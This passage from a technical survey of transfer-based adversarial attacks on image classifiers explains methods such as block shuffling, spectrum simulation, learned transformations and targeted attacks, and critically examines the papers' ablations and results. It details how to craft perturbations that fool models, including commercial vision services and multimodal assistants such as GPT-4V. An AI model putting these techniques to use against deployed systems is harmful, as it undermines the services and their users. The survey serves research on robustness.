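- Cutmix pastes a patch of another photograph over part of the image. It beat the dimmed copies on ordinary networks, lost to them on adversarially trained ones, and did much worse than Admix overall.
- Mixup improved when they stopped blending the labels. Admix with blended labels did better than either version of mixup, so the smaller share of the second picture seems to matter more than the label.

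They suggest that mixing in a little of an image from another class moves the original image closer to a decision boundary, where the gradient gives a more accurate direction. They take cutmix's weaker results as support, since pasting in a patch doesn't necessarily move an image towards the boundary. But cutmix also hides part of the original image, which could explain its results equally well.

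### Changing the frequencies

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from slow shading across the whole image to fine detail. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, built an attack that changes these coefficients at random:

$$T(x) = \text{DCT}^{-1}\big(\text{DCT}(x + \xi) \odot M\big)$$

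The attack, called spectrum simulation, makes each copy in three operations:

1. Add Gaussian noise $\xi$ with a standard deviation of 16, the same as the budget.
2. Apply the DCT to each colour channel and multiply every coefficient by its own random factor from 0.5 to 1.5. The grid $M$ holds these factors, and $\odot$ multiplies two grids entry by entry.
3. Convert the result back into pixels.

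The attacker averages the gradients of 20 such copies at each step. The copies look like the original with altered colours.

Long and colleagues argue that networks tend to use the same regions of a picture but rely on different frequencies. To show this, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each DCT coefficient, and found that the resulting maps differed clearly between networks. When they averaged one surrogate's map over the transformed copies, it covered almost all the frequencies that stood out in the other networks' maps. They also prove that the transformation changes the surrogate's map, but not that it makes the map more like a victim's. Almost any transformation would change the map in some way.

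Long and colleagues' main ablation removes the DCT and applies the same noise and random factors directly to the pixels. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the frequency version's average success over six networks was 15.0 points higher. They conclude that frequencies capture more of the essential differences between models. But scaling every pixel by its own random factor covers the picture in speckle, while scaling a DCT coefficient changes one pattern evenly across the picture. If the pixel version used the same strength without retuning, it may have done worse because it damaged the image more.

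The DCT itself adds little to the cost. With Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate, an example took 3.78 seconds, of which the DCT and its inverse took 0.58. Most of the time goes into the 20 gradients, so a fair comparison needs another attack that also computes about 20. The paper includes one, called variance tuning, which samples 20 gradients at random points near the current image. Averaged over five victims, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

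| Attack | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 45.4 |
| Variance tuning with momentum | 67.5 |
| Dimmed copies with Nesterov momentum | 72.4 |
| Spectrum simulation with momentum | 83.9 |

The lead of about 16 points over variance tuning suggests that the kind of change matters as well as the number of gradients.

Style mixing (2023) changes a picture's textures and colours with a style-transfer network, which repaints one image in the style of another. It then blends the repainted picture with the original so that the surrogate can still recognise the object. This changes the picture's appearance more than random frequency factors do, but the attacker needs a second network.

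### A different change for each block

The earlier transformations apply one kind of change to the whole image. *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) introduced the structure-invariant attack (SIA), which cuts the image at random into a 3 by 3 grid and applies one random operation to each block. The ten possible operations are vertical and horizontal shifts, vertical and horizontal flips, rotation by 180 degrees, dimming, added noise, resizing, a DCT change and dropout. At each step, the attack makes 20 such images and averages their gradients.

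The blocks stay in place, which preserves the image's "structure", defined in the paper as the relative positions of the block centres. A dog's head may be upside down within its block, for example, but the block stays at the same end of the body. Wang and colleagues argue that people and networks can therefore still recognise the dog.

They assumed that more varied images improve transfer as long as the meaning survives. To check this, they measured how far the transformed images from five earlier attacks were from the originals, using LPIPS, a distance based on a network's internal features. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, dimmed copies had an average distance of 0.48 and a success rate of 79.3% on Inception v3, while Admix had an average distance of 0.73 and a success rate of 83.6%. But Admix averages 15 gradients per step and the dimmed copies only 5, so this comparison can't show whether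 the higher success rate comes from diversity or from extra computation.

The ablations are better evidence because they keep the number of copies the same. The table shows average success over seven victim models, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate.

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| All ten operations | 92.1 |
| Without dropout | 90.7 |
| Without horizontal flips | 88.4 |
| Without rotation | 88.3 |
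| DCT change only (the weakest single operation) | 67.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 59.7 |

No operation was essential, but the full set did far better than the weakest operation alone. The researchers also applied the same operations to the whole image, using nine in a row for the 3 by 3 setting. This beat MI-FGSM but was consistently worse than SIA, so the operations alone did not explain SIA's results, and dividing the image also helped.

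SIA also transferred between different kinds of network. When Wang and colleagues used several convolutional networks together as surrogates, it fooled two transformers, ViT and Swin, on 94.9% and 99.3% of images. The ranking of some older attacks depended on the surrogate. Admix beat DI when the surrogate was a convolutional network but did worse than DI when the surrogate was a transformer.

### Shuffling the blocks

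If transfer depended on keeping the blocks in place, shuffling them should ruin the attack. Xiaosen Wang, who worked on Admix and SIA, also took part in an attack that shuffles them on purpose. Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*, call it BSR. It works as follows:

1. Cut the image at random into a 2 by 2 grid.
2. Put the four blocks in a random order.
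3. Rotate each block by its own random angle of up to 24 degrees either way, cut off whatever extends beyond the edges, and fill the gaps with zeros.
4. Repeat this 20 times, average the gradients and update the original image with momentum.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog from the side, and the cuts happen to separate it into four parts.

| Original, left | Original, right | Shuffled, left | Shuffled, right |
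|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Back and tail | Front legs | Hind legs |
| Front legs | Hind legs | Back and tail | Head |

Everything inside a block stays recognisable, including the eyes, the fur and the paws, but the blocks are arranged differently, so the head is now below the hind legs and no longer meets the neck. The attack moves each block's gradient back to the block's original position before it updates the picture.

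Four blocks have 24 possible orders. The head stays in its original corner in 6 of them and is directly above the front legs in 4. Only one order leaves the whole picture intact. A gradient that depends on one of these arrangements therefore appears in only a few of the copies.

Suppose brightening one pixel near the dog's eye changes the surrogate's loss by −0.2 per unit through the texture of the eye, wherever the block is placed. It also changes the loss by +0.5 per unit when the head is in its original corner, because this surrogate has learned to associate that corner with a head. The total slope on the original picture is +0.3, so an ordinary attack brightens the pixel. The head is in its original corner in 6 of the 24 block orders, so the position effect averages 0.5 × 6/24 = 0.125 and the total slope becomes −0.075. BSR therefore darkens the pixel on average. If a victim's loss depends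 on the eye's texture in the same way but not on the head's position, darkening the pixel raises that loss.

Wang and colleagues explain BSR in terms of attention heatmaps, which mark the image regions that most affect a model's prediction. They found that examples from earlier attacks produced different heatmaps on the surrogate and the victims. Shuffling the image also changes the surrogate's heatmap, even after the heatmap's parts are moved back to their original positions. They argue that a perturbation effective across all these heatmaps should also work across different models.

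The table gives their results with Inception v3 as the surrogate. All the attacks include momentum.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Inception v4 (%) | ResNet-101 (%) | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 64.4 | 53.5 | 9.5 |
| Dimmed copies | 5 | 69.5 | 63.5 | 17.4 |
| Admix | 15 | 82.2 | 73.8 | 19.8 |
| BSR | 20 | 96.2 | 90.5 | 29.3 |

BSR beats Admix by a large margin with a modest increase in computation. In a separate ablation, shuffling or rotating alone beat MI-FGSM, and combining them worked best.

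Other combinations greatly increased success against the adversarially trained victim. Adding dimmed copies to BSR raised it from 29.3% to 59.2%, and adding Admix instead raised it to 68.0%. These combinations require a lot of computation. For example, dimming each of 20 shuffled images to five levels requires 100 gradients per step. However, Admix did better than BSR on this victim when each was combined with DI and gradient blurring, reaching 53.4% compared with 50.0%.

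BSR's success weakens the reasoning behind SIA, since the blocks evidently don't need to keep their relative positions. The content inside each block may be enough to keep the gradient useful, at least when the blocks are large. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) also starts from differences in attention between models, and uses interpolation and selective rotation to make one surrogate focus on different parts of an object. In its experiments, the attack succeeds more often on average than earlier attacks, and its results vary less.

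### Bending the picture

Cutting a picture leaves sharp seams that no photograph has. Warping avoids them by moving every pixel a slightly different distance:

$$T(x)(u) = x\big(u + d(u)\big)$$

Here $u$ is a position in the new image, and the displacement $d(u)$ determines where the attack reads the old image. If $d$ changes smoothly across the image, lines bend and parts of the object grow or shrink, but neighbouring pixels stay close together.

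*Boosting Adversarial Transferability across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of elastic deformation in an attack called DeCoWA to give the transformed images richer local detail. A random displacement field can badly distort the whole object, so DeCoWA adjusts the strength and direction of the warping.

"Model genus" means the broad kind of network, such as convolutional networks or transformers. The paper reports that adversarial examples made on one kind substantially impair the other in image classification, video action recognition and audio sound recognition.

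*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), by another group, used DeCoWA as a baseline. Its results suggest that even with warping, the attack's success still depends on the surrogate. With one surrogate, DeCoWA fooled the ten other networks on between 53.7% and 97.7% of images. With another, the range was narrower, from 71.7% to 83.7%.

Block stretch and shrink lies between cutting and warping. It enlarges some blocks of the picture and shrinks others but keeps them in order, which changes the object's proportions but not its layout. In the paper that introduced it, the attack had the highest success rate in eight of nine tests against defences.

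Spatial-invariance diversity (ICCV 2025) varies where the content appears rather than its shape. At each step, it gives the surrogate the image at several sizes and positions, while DI uses only one size and position.

In August 2026, *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* argued against bending the image. Its attack changes the image's perspective, as if a camera had viewed a flat print of it from another angle. Such a change has eight adjustable numbers, or degrees of freedom, and keeps straight lines straight. Huang used random transformations of the same kind in the 2017 competition.

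The researchers tested whether more degrees of freedom would help, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Thin-plate spline warping has 18, because it moves nine control points independently in two directions and bends the image smoothly between them. Elastic deformation gives nearly every pixel its own displacement. They tried both at a range of strengths. Elastic deformation worked best at a strength of about 30, but its success rate stayed below 70%, more than 10 points below the perspective attack.

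The researchers conclude that warping damages the geometry of objects and produces unreliable gradients. Their comparison was fair to the alternatives in one respect, because they tuned the warping strength instead of choosing a single value. But the elastic version they describe has no control like DeCoWA's, which is designed to limit such damage. The result is therefore evidence against unrestricted warping and partly supports the concern that led to DeCoWA.

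### Choosing operations during the attack

All these attacks fix their operations in advance. Three other methods learn their transformations instead. ATTA (2021) trains a network to transform images so that the perturbation stops working, and then looks for perturbations that survive these transformations. AutoMA searches for a good sequence of operations with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices according to a numerical reward. AITL trains a network to predict suitable operations for each image. All three need additional training before the attack.

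In *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues introduced L2T, which does its learning during the attack. To motivate the method, they tried all 125 three-step sequences of five operations on one image, using ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The best sequence fooled all nine victim models. Shuffling, rotating and shuffling again fooled more of them than one sequence of three different operations. Ten steps would give $5^{10}$ sequences, almost ten million, and a transfer attacker couldn't test them on the victim anyway.

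L2T therefore keeps a probability for each operation and adjusts it using the surrogate's loss. The pool has ten categories, including rotation, shuffling, mixing, masking, cropping and spectrum changes. Each category contains ten versions with different settings, which makes 100 operations. Each step has four parts:

1. Draw ten pairs of operations according to the current probabilities.
2. Apply each pair to the image, average the ten gradients and update the image with momentum.
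3. Apply the same pairs to the updated image and measure the surrogate's loss for each.
4. Raise the probabilities of operations that occurred in pairs with a high loss.

For a pair $\varphi$ of operations $a$ and $b$, the probability is $P(\varphi) = p_a p_b$. The score for operation $a$ adds up the loss over all sampled pairs, weighted by how much each pair's probability depends on $p_a$:

$$g_a = \sum_{l=1}^{10} L\big(f(\varphi_l(x_t)), y\big)\,\frac{\partial P(\varphi_l)}{\partial p_a}, \qquad p_a \leftarrow p_a + \rho\, g_a$$

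The learning rate $\rho$ is 0.01. For a pair containing $a$ and $b$, the derivative is $p_b$. Operations that L2T did not draw get no score. The method favors operations under which the updated image has a high loss, on the assumption that this will also improve transfer.

With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, applying two operations at a time instead of one raised average success on nine victims from 80.89% to 88.98%. Applying five added only another 2.29 points. Removing a single category from the pool lowered success by between 3.1 points (for mixing or translation) and 14.2 points (for shuffling). The largest loss is much larger than any in SIA's ablation, where removing any one operation lowered success by less than 4 points.

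Zhu and colleagues also compared L2T with choosing transformations at random. Random choice succeeded on 43.0% to 65.1% of images across nine settings, and L2T succeeded on 78.8% to 96.2%. They conclude that the attack needs carefully chosen operations.

The gap is surprisingly large given how little L2T can learn during an attack. Ten steps with ten pairs of operations each give 200 draws, so each of the 100 operations comes up only twice on average. In another ablation, L2T used one pair per step, or 20 draws in total, and still reached 75.7%, while random choice averaged about 54% in the other test. The random baseline may therefore have differed from L2T in something besides the learned probabilities, such as which settings it used or how many copies it averaged. A random baseline with the same pool and number of pairs, but fixed equal probabilities, would settle the question.

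L2T's average success rate rose from 89.47% at 10 steps to 94.77% at 100, while Admix stayed at about 71% and a version of spectrum simulation fell from 73% to 70%. L2T's lead over the best older attack varied with the surrogate and was only 2.1 points with Inception v3, where the runner-up was the same version of spectrum simulation.

The team also made adversarial examples using two convolutional networks and two transformers together, then sent them to commercial services. L2T beat the strongest older attack by 8.7 points on Google Vision and by 12.6 on Microsoft's Azure AI. Its success rate was nearly 100% on GPT-4V and Google's Bard, two earlier systems that take both images and text.

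### Adding random perturbations to the operators

OPS, one of the attacks that Wang and colleagues cite in their 2026 review, combines transformation operators with random perturbations of the input. It comes from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (2025). In outline, the attack solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{T,\,r}\big[L(f(T(x + \delta + r)), y)\big]$$

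where $T$ is a random operator and $r$ is a random perturbation. The attacker draws new values of both throughout the attack.

A "hypothesis space" is the set of functions that a model could have learned. Each combination of an operator $T$ and a perturbation $r$ turns the surrogate into a slightly different function, which extends the model augmentation behind the dimmed copies. The operator can change the image substantially, for example by resizing it, while the perturbation produces images close to the current one.

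The number of gradients can grow quickly. An attack that uses 10 operators and tries each with 10 perturbations needs 100 gradients per step. An attacker can draw fewer combinations, but this makes the average noisier.

Spectrum simulation had already combined perturbations and operators in a simpler form, adding noise before changing the frequencies. Long and colleagues found that the noise and the frequency changes each improved transfer, and that using both worked best. OPS extends this combination to a wider range of operators. Measuring how much each part contributes would require comparing the operators alone, the perturbations alone and both together, with the same number of gradients in each case.

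### When a transformation goes too far

Most of these papers found that transfer success rises with the strength of the transformation and then falls. This should be expected, because a transformation that changes almost nothing gives almost the same gradient as the original image, while one that destroys the object gives a gradient for an image that no longer shows it.

| Attack | Setting | Where success peaked, or the value chosen |
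|---|---|---|
| Admix | Strength of the added picture | 0.2 |
| Spectrum simulation | Largest change to a coefficient | 50% |
| SIA | Blocks per side | 3 |
| BSR | Blocks per side | 2 chosen; success fell above 3 |
| BSR | Largest rotation | 24 degrees |
| Elastic deformation | Strength | about 30 |

A strong random change makes the gradient noisier as well as removing meaning from the image, so the peaks do not show how much meaning an image can lose. The gradient of each copy is the average gradient over all possible copies plus a random deviation. Averaging 20 independent copies leaves that average unchanged and reduces the typical deviation to $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 22%, of its size for one copy. If the changes have destroyed the object, the average itself points in a poor direction, and more copies don't help.

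The papers on SIA and BSR both attribute the decline in success with more blocks to noise. In both, extra copies stopped helping at around 20, so noise was probably not the main limit at the chosen settings, though it could be with more blocks. Increasing the number of blocks and copies together would test this. Success would recover if noise were the cause, but not if the blocks had become too small to carry the information the attack needs.

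Inception v3 still classified about 86.8% of BSR's shuffled and rotated images correctly, which is a direct measure of how much meaning survives. The remaining 13% can have a disproportionate influence on the attack. With cross-entropy, the size of an untargeted gradient is proportional to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. Suppose the surrogate gives the true class a probability of 99% on 17 of 20 copies and 20% on the other 3. The factors are then 0.01 and 0.8, and if the copies are otherwise alike, the 3 hard ones supply about 93% of the total weight in the average.

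This imbalance is strongest at the start, because as the attack succeeds, the probability of the true class falls on all the copies and their weights become more equal. The first steps therefore depend mostly on the copies to which the surrogate gives the lowest true-class probability. These copies may be useful because they show how the surrogate responds when a familiar cue is missing, or the object may no longer be visible in them. Scaling every copy's gradient to the same size before averaging would help show which of these matters more.

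## 2022 to 2025: transformations designed for targeted attacks

An untargeted attack can succeed by spoiling the cues for the true class, which different models tend to find in the same parts of a picture. A targeted attack has to add cues for another class, and a victim model may rely on a different part of the picture for that class. *Everywhere Attack* describes an adversarial example made on VGG-16 with "marmoset" as the target class. Heatmaps for this label highlighted the lower part of a flower crown in VGG-16 but the lower right of the picture in ResNet-50. The example failed on all three victim models.

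Harsh transformations may also suit targeted attacks better than untargeted ones. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* that an untargeted attack's gradient varies widely between very different copies of an image because no fixed class guides it. In a targeted attack, the gradient from every copy pushes the image towards the same label.

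### Printing the image on an object

People can recognise a picture on a mug or a cushion, although the surface bends it and the light changes its colours. Byun, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*, reasoned that an image which really looks like the target class to the surrogate should pass the same test. Their attack, ODI, works as follows at each step:

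1. Pick a 3D model of a package, a pillow or a book at random, give it a random plain colour, and place the current image on its surface.
2. Choose random camera angles, a random camera distance, and a random brightness and position for the light.
3. Render the object in front of a random background and give the result to the surrogate.
4. Compute the gradient back through the renderer to the pixels of the flat image, and update that image with momentum and blurring.

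The finished example is an ordinary flat picture. Byun and colleagues used the logit loss, 300 steps and a budget of 16. They made examples on four surrogates and tested each set on nine victims, two of them adversarially trained. The table shows targeted success rates averaged over the nine victims. "Resizing" means resized-diverse-inputs, and the last two columns add variance tuning, which samples many nearby gradients at every step.

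| Surrogate | Resizing (%) | Seconds per image | ODI (%) | Seconds per image | ODI with variance tuning (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.1 | 2.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 | 60.8 | 57.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2 | 2.5 | 42.6 | 6.2 | 51.6 | 71.7 |
| VGG-16 | 14.9 | 5.4 | 37.7 | 9.0 | 45.7 | 71.9 |
| Inception v3 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 16.9 | 5.5 | 29.9 | 62.6 |

ODI helped most where resizing had transferred poorly. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised the success rate from 32.4% to 67.4% on Inception v3, but only from 82.9% to 86.8% on DenseNet-121. Attacks without variance tuning made the two adversarially trained victim models predict the target class for at most 1.7% of images.

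The paper's main claim is an improvement from 28.3% to 47.0%. The attack that reached 47.0% includes variance tuning and takes about a minute per image. The 28.3% is an average of the best older attack for each surrogate, and those attacks took 11 to 26 seconds. Replacing resizing with ODI and changing nothing else raises the average over all four surrogates from 20.3% to 37.6%.

The choice of object made a large difference. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, books averaged 38.8%, pillows 38.5% and packages 36.4%, but T-shirts averaged 21.4% and balls 19.0%, both below the 24.2% for plain resizing. So rendering in 3D does not help by itself, and a surface that hides or distorts much of the picture can make transfer worse. The final attack uses the three objects that did best on these victims, which together reached 42.6%, compared with 39.7% for all six. An attacker who never sees the victims'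 output could not choose objects this way.

### The whole picture and a crop

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that produces the target class on many different pictures. Attackers normally need a large collection of pictures to compute one. Wei and colleagues looked for a similar effect within one picture, and called it self-universality. At each step they cut out a random region covering a tenth of the original image and enlarge it to full size. They then add the same full-size perturbation $\delta$ to the whole image and to the enlarged crop, and lower

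$$L(f(x+\delta), y^t) + L(f(\hat{x}+\delta), y^t) - \lambda \cos\big(f_l(x+\delta),\, f_l(\hat{x}+\delta)\big)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the enlarged crop, $f_l$ is the output of an intermediate layer and $\lambda$ is 0.001. The first two terms push both pictures towards the target class, and the last makes their internal features more alike.

A simplified example shows why alignment favours the perturbation's features. Suppose a layer has three features, with values (4, 1, 0) for the whole picture and (1, 5, 0) for the crop. The cosine between them is 0.43. If the perturbation adds 6 to the third feature in both, the cosine rises to 0.79. Only the perturbation is certain to be in both inputs, so strengthening the features it adds is an easy way to increase their similarity.

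Wei and colleagues made adversarial examples on each of four networks and tested them on the other three. All their attacks used DI, blurring and momentum, with a budget of 16. The table shows the percentage of targeted attacks that succeeded on DenseNet-121 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.1 | 39.7 | 44.3 |
| Cross-entropy with self-universality | 6.2 | 27.8 | 54.2 |
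| Logit loss | 30.4 | 64.4 | 71.8 |
| Logit loss with self-universality | 23.8 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Self-universality needs long optimization runs, and it helps the logit loss much less than it helps cross-entropy. Wei and colleagues explain that the logit loss can keep improving without limit, so it outweighs the cosine similarity term, which cannot exceed 1. Examples made on poor surrogates still transferred poorly with self-universality added. Those made on Inception v3 with the logit loss succeeded on at most 7.4% of images.

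The attack processes two images per step instead of one. Wei and colleagues measured 2.3 seconds per example on their equipment, compared with 2.6 for ODI. Adding self-universality to ODI raised the success rate from 81.0% to 91.7% on VGG-16 and from 66.9% to 72.0% on Inception v3.

### Resizing over a wider range

In *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2024) returned to resizing, the oldest of these transformations. They removed the padding that DI and resized-diverse-inputs use, kept the same range of sizes and the same probability, and found that plain resizing did better than either method. They then used a much wider range of sizes, both enlarging and shrinking the image.

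The main test added each transformation to an attack that used momentum and blurring. The attack ran for 900 steps on a ResNet-50 surrogate with a perturbation budget of 16. The victims were seven convolutional networks and seven transformers. Every attack in the table used one transformed image per step.

| Transformation | Average targeted success (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.28 |
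| DI | 22.4 | 0.29 |
| Resized-diverse-inputs | 27.3 | 0.29 |
| Plain resizing, wide range | 54.7 | 0.31 |
| ODI | 58.1 | 4.08 |
| Block shuffling and rotation (BSR) | 60.0 | 1.14 |
| S4ST | 79.8 | 0.41 |

Plain resizing came within four points of ODI in less than a tenth of the time. ODI also varies the image's apparent size by changing the camera's distance, so some of its advantage over DI probably comes from size rather than from bent surfaces and lighting.

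S4ST, the group's full attack, builds on resizing in three ways. It first applies one random operation, such as a flip or a rotation, to the whole image. It also divides the image into six blocks and resizes each one independently. When it enlarges the image, it crops a random region and scales that up to the original dimensions, so the surrogate's input stays the same size. The random operation and the blocks each added about 15 points alone, and together they raised the average from 59.9% to 79.8%.

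*S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, separates the effect of range from the effect of method. Retuning DI raised its average from 22.4% to 36.6%, and retuning the resized version raised that version's average from 27.3% to 41.7%. Combining the two, so that the image could both grow and shrink, gave 56.8%, almost the same as plain resizing at 57.2%. The older methods had therefore missed most of the benefit because their settings were too mild. In a comparison of single operations at various strengths, resizing peaked at 58.0%, ahead of shearing at 48.8% and perspective changes at 48.4%.

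S4ST's reported speed relative to ODI depends on the set-up. In Peng and colleagues' test, S4ST took a tenth of ODI's time per image. Liu and colleagues processed ten images at once with every method and measured 1.45 seconds for S4ST and 5.11 for ODI, so S4ST took 28% of ODI's time. Their revised S4ST, which replaces the earlier random operations mostly with colour changes, reached 83.0% on the same 14 victim models.

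Peng and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision and scored the results as Zhao and colleagues had. Over five target classes, S4ST had an average success rate of 57% with one surrogate and 70% with four. M3D, which trains a separate image generator for each target class, averaged 35%. The scoring was lenient for both methods, since it accepted "dog" for "bulldog" and "owl" for "grey owl".

### Mixing features inside the surrogate

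All of these methods change the picture before it reaches the surrogate. Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, changed what happens inside it. Their clean feature mixup (CFM) first passes a batch of unaltered pictures through the surrogate and stores the outputs of its deeper layers. During the attack, some of those layers, drawn at random at each step, mix the stored values into the current ones:

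$$h' = (1-\alpha) \odot h + \alpha \odot c$$

Here $h$ holds the features of the picture under attack, and $c$ holds the stored features of a random picture in the batch. The list $\alpha$ has a separate random ratio for each channel (one of the feature maps that a layer produces). Mixing in $c$ pulls the prediction towards another picture's class, or back towards the true class if $c$ comes from the same picture. Byun and colleagues call both effects competition, and argue that the perturbation must use many different features to overcome them.

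Suppose the surrogate predicts the target class when certain channels add up to at least 3, the clean values are all zero, and the ratios are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A perturbation that adds 10 to a single channel falls short 30% of the time, whenever that channel's ratio exceeds 0.7. Adding 5 to each of two channels falls short only 18% of the time, because both ratios have to be high for that to happen. Spreading the same total over more channels makes the attack more reliable on the surrogate, and perhaps on a victim that lacks one of the features.

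Admix, which blends another photograph into the pixels, looks similar but can't produce the same effect. Mixing an image with its own clean copy at the pixel level gives

$$(1-\alpha)(x+\delta) + \alpha x = x + (1-\alpha)\delta$$

which is the same picture with a fainter perturbation. Inside the network, separate ratios can remove one of the perturbation's features and leave another intact. CFM also avoids the early layers, whose features vary too much when the input moves or changes size.

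CFM adds one forward pass to store the clean features and a little arithmetic at each step, whereas Admix multiplies the number of gradients to compute. Byun and colleagues ran CFM with the logit loss and random resizing for 300 steps, at a perturbation budget of 16, and tested it on 20 models, including transformers and defended networks. CFM needs other images in the batch, because an attacker with a single image can mix in only that image's own features.

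Liu and colleagues later compared CFM with several of the methods above, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten target classes and 15 victim models, five of them trained for robustness. Self-universality averaged 26.8%, ODI 54.2%, CFM 71.5% and S4ST 77.7%. M3D, whose generators needed 50,000 training images, averaged 63.8%. CFM's lead over self-universality is partly due to resizing, because they ran CFM with resized-diverse-inputs and self-universality with DI. Liu and colleagues also invented S4ST, the method with the highest average.

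### A target in every block

The Everywhere attack responds to the marmoset problem. If the attacker can't know which part of the image a victim model will use to recognise the target class, the perturbation can try to put the target in many places. Each step applies DI, then cuts the image into a 4 by 4 grid and picks nine of the 16 blocks at random. The attack makes a separate picture from each selected block, keeping the block in its original position and filling the rest with the data set's average colour. The surrogate processes these nine pictures and the whole image, all with the same target class, and the attacker updates the image with the combined gradient. Block attacks such as BSR keep all the blocks in the image, whereas in Everywhere each selected block also has to produce the target class on its own.

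The tests used four surrogates, 200 steps and a perturbation budget of 16. For each surrogate, the victims were the other three networks and Swin, a transformer. *Everywhere Attack* claims that the method improves the logit attack by 28.8% to 300% in relative terms. The table shows the underlying success rates, averaged over the four victims. The last two columns show the results of adding the method to CFM.

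| Surrogate | Logit loss (%) | With Everywhere (%) | Gain in points | Relative gain | CFM (%) | CFM with Everywhere (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.6 | 49.7 | 11.1 | 29% | 60.9 | 69.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2 | 38.5 | 14.3 | 59% | 51.6 | 61.4 |
| VGG-16 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 7.5 | 97% | 17.7 | 26.1 |
| Inception v3 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 | 300% | 12.7 | 26.8 |

The 300% gain is the smallest in percentage points, and the attack still fails more than 90% of the time. Against three further transformers, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, a 66.7% improvement was a rise from 0.6% to 1.0%. The gains at the top of the table matter more to an attacker. Even so, CFM without the blocks beat the logit loss with the blocks on every surrogate. Combining CFM with the blocks worked best. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding the blocks raised CFM's successes on Google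 Cloud Vision from 26 to 47 out of 100 images.

The paper doesn't report the time per image, but the surrogate processes ten pictures per step instead of one, or 2,000 over the whole run instead of 200. Extra copies alone can produce gains of this size. When Liu and colleagues gave ODI ten random copies per step instead of one, its average success rose from 73.7% to 87.0% on convolutional networks and from 42.5% to 63.6% on transformers. The Everywhere tests don't include an attack that uses the same computation on ten randomly resized copies of the whole picture, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from the blocks.

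To check the explanation, the paper measures what share of the region that a victim uses for the target class also lies in the surrogate's region. For examples made on VGG-16 with cross-entropy, adding the blocks raised this share from 38% to 65% on ResNet-50 and from 25% to 50% on Inception v3. But the share can rise just because the surrogate's region grows, and it would reach 100% if that region covered the whole picture. Even with these higher shares, the same attack succeeded on only 16.4% of images on ResNet-50 and 1.8% on Inception v3.

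### From parts of one image to other models

These attacks all assume that a perturbation which works across parts or copies of one image will also work across models. Wei and colleagues based this assumption on an experiment with DenseNet-121. They computed a perturbation for each picture, added it to all the others, and counted how many the network then assigned to the target class. They tested plain I-FGSM and an attack that adds random resizing (DI), blurring and momentum. The second attack, already known to transfer better between models, produced perturbations that worked on more pictures in every case. However, the experiment compares only two attacks, which differ in three ways, and random resizing could improve transfer across both pictures and models without one causing the other.

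Peng and colleagues called resizing both sufficient and necessary, in an empirical sense, for targeted transfer. They resized finished adversarial examples to several sizes and measured how far the surrogate's original top 50 classes had fallen in its ranking. Attacks that pushed these classes further down also transferred better, even when they involved no resizing. But a stronger targeted attack would probably push the original classes down at every size, so the correlation can't establish that resizing is necessary. In their own results, BSR beat plain resizing without changing the image's size.

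Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence for a link between how well an adversarial example survives transformation and how well it transfers. They made examples on a surrogate model, ResNet-50, with 12 attacks under 40 settings. They then rotated, resized or otherwise changed the finished examples and measured survival as how strongly the surrogate still predicted the target class. Survival under most geometric changes correlated closely with success on 14 victim models, but survival under colour changes did so only among settings of the same attack. They also chose the settings for their own attack, S4ST, by searching for the highest average survival on the surrogate, using 50 images and no access to any victim. During the search, average survival broadly followed the true success rate.

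All those examples came from one surrogate, and the link may not hold between surrogates. *Everywhere Attack* repeats Zhao and colleagues' grey-image test on all four surrogates. The test adds one perturbation to 1,000 pictures. The table compares the results, measured on the network that produced the perturbation, with the average transfer rates of the ordinary logit attack.

| Surrogate | Pictures that one perturbation moves to the target class (%) | Average success on victims (%) |
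|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 64.9 | 7.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 20.7 | 38.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Inception v3 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

VGG-16's perturbations were by far the most universal, yet its adversarial examples transferred much less often than those of ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different perturbations. Still, a perturbation can work on most images by exploiting a peculiarity of one network.

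Ablations are a closer test of cause and effect. With cross-entropy, Wei and colleagues' starting attack averaged 9.8% over their four surrogates. The most direct form of the idea is to attack the crop as well as the whole picture. This raised the average only to 10.9%, although it doubled the number of images processed. Aligning the features then raised it to 15.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the perturbation dominate the surrogate's internal features rather than from requiring it to work on part of the image.

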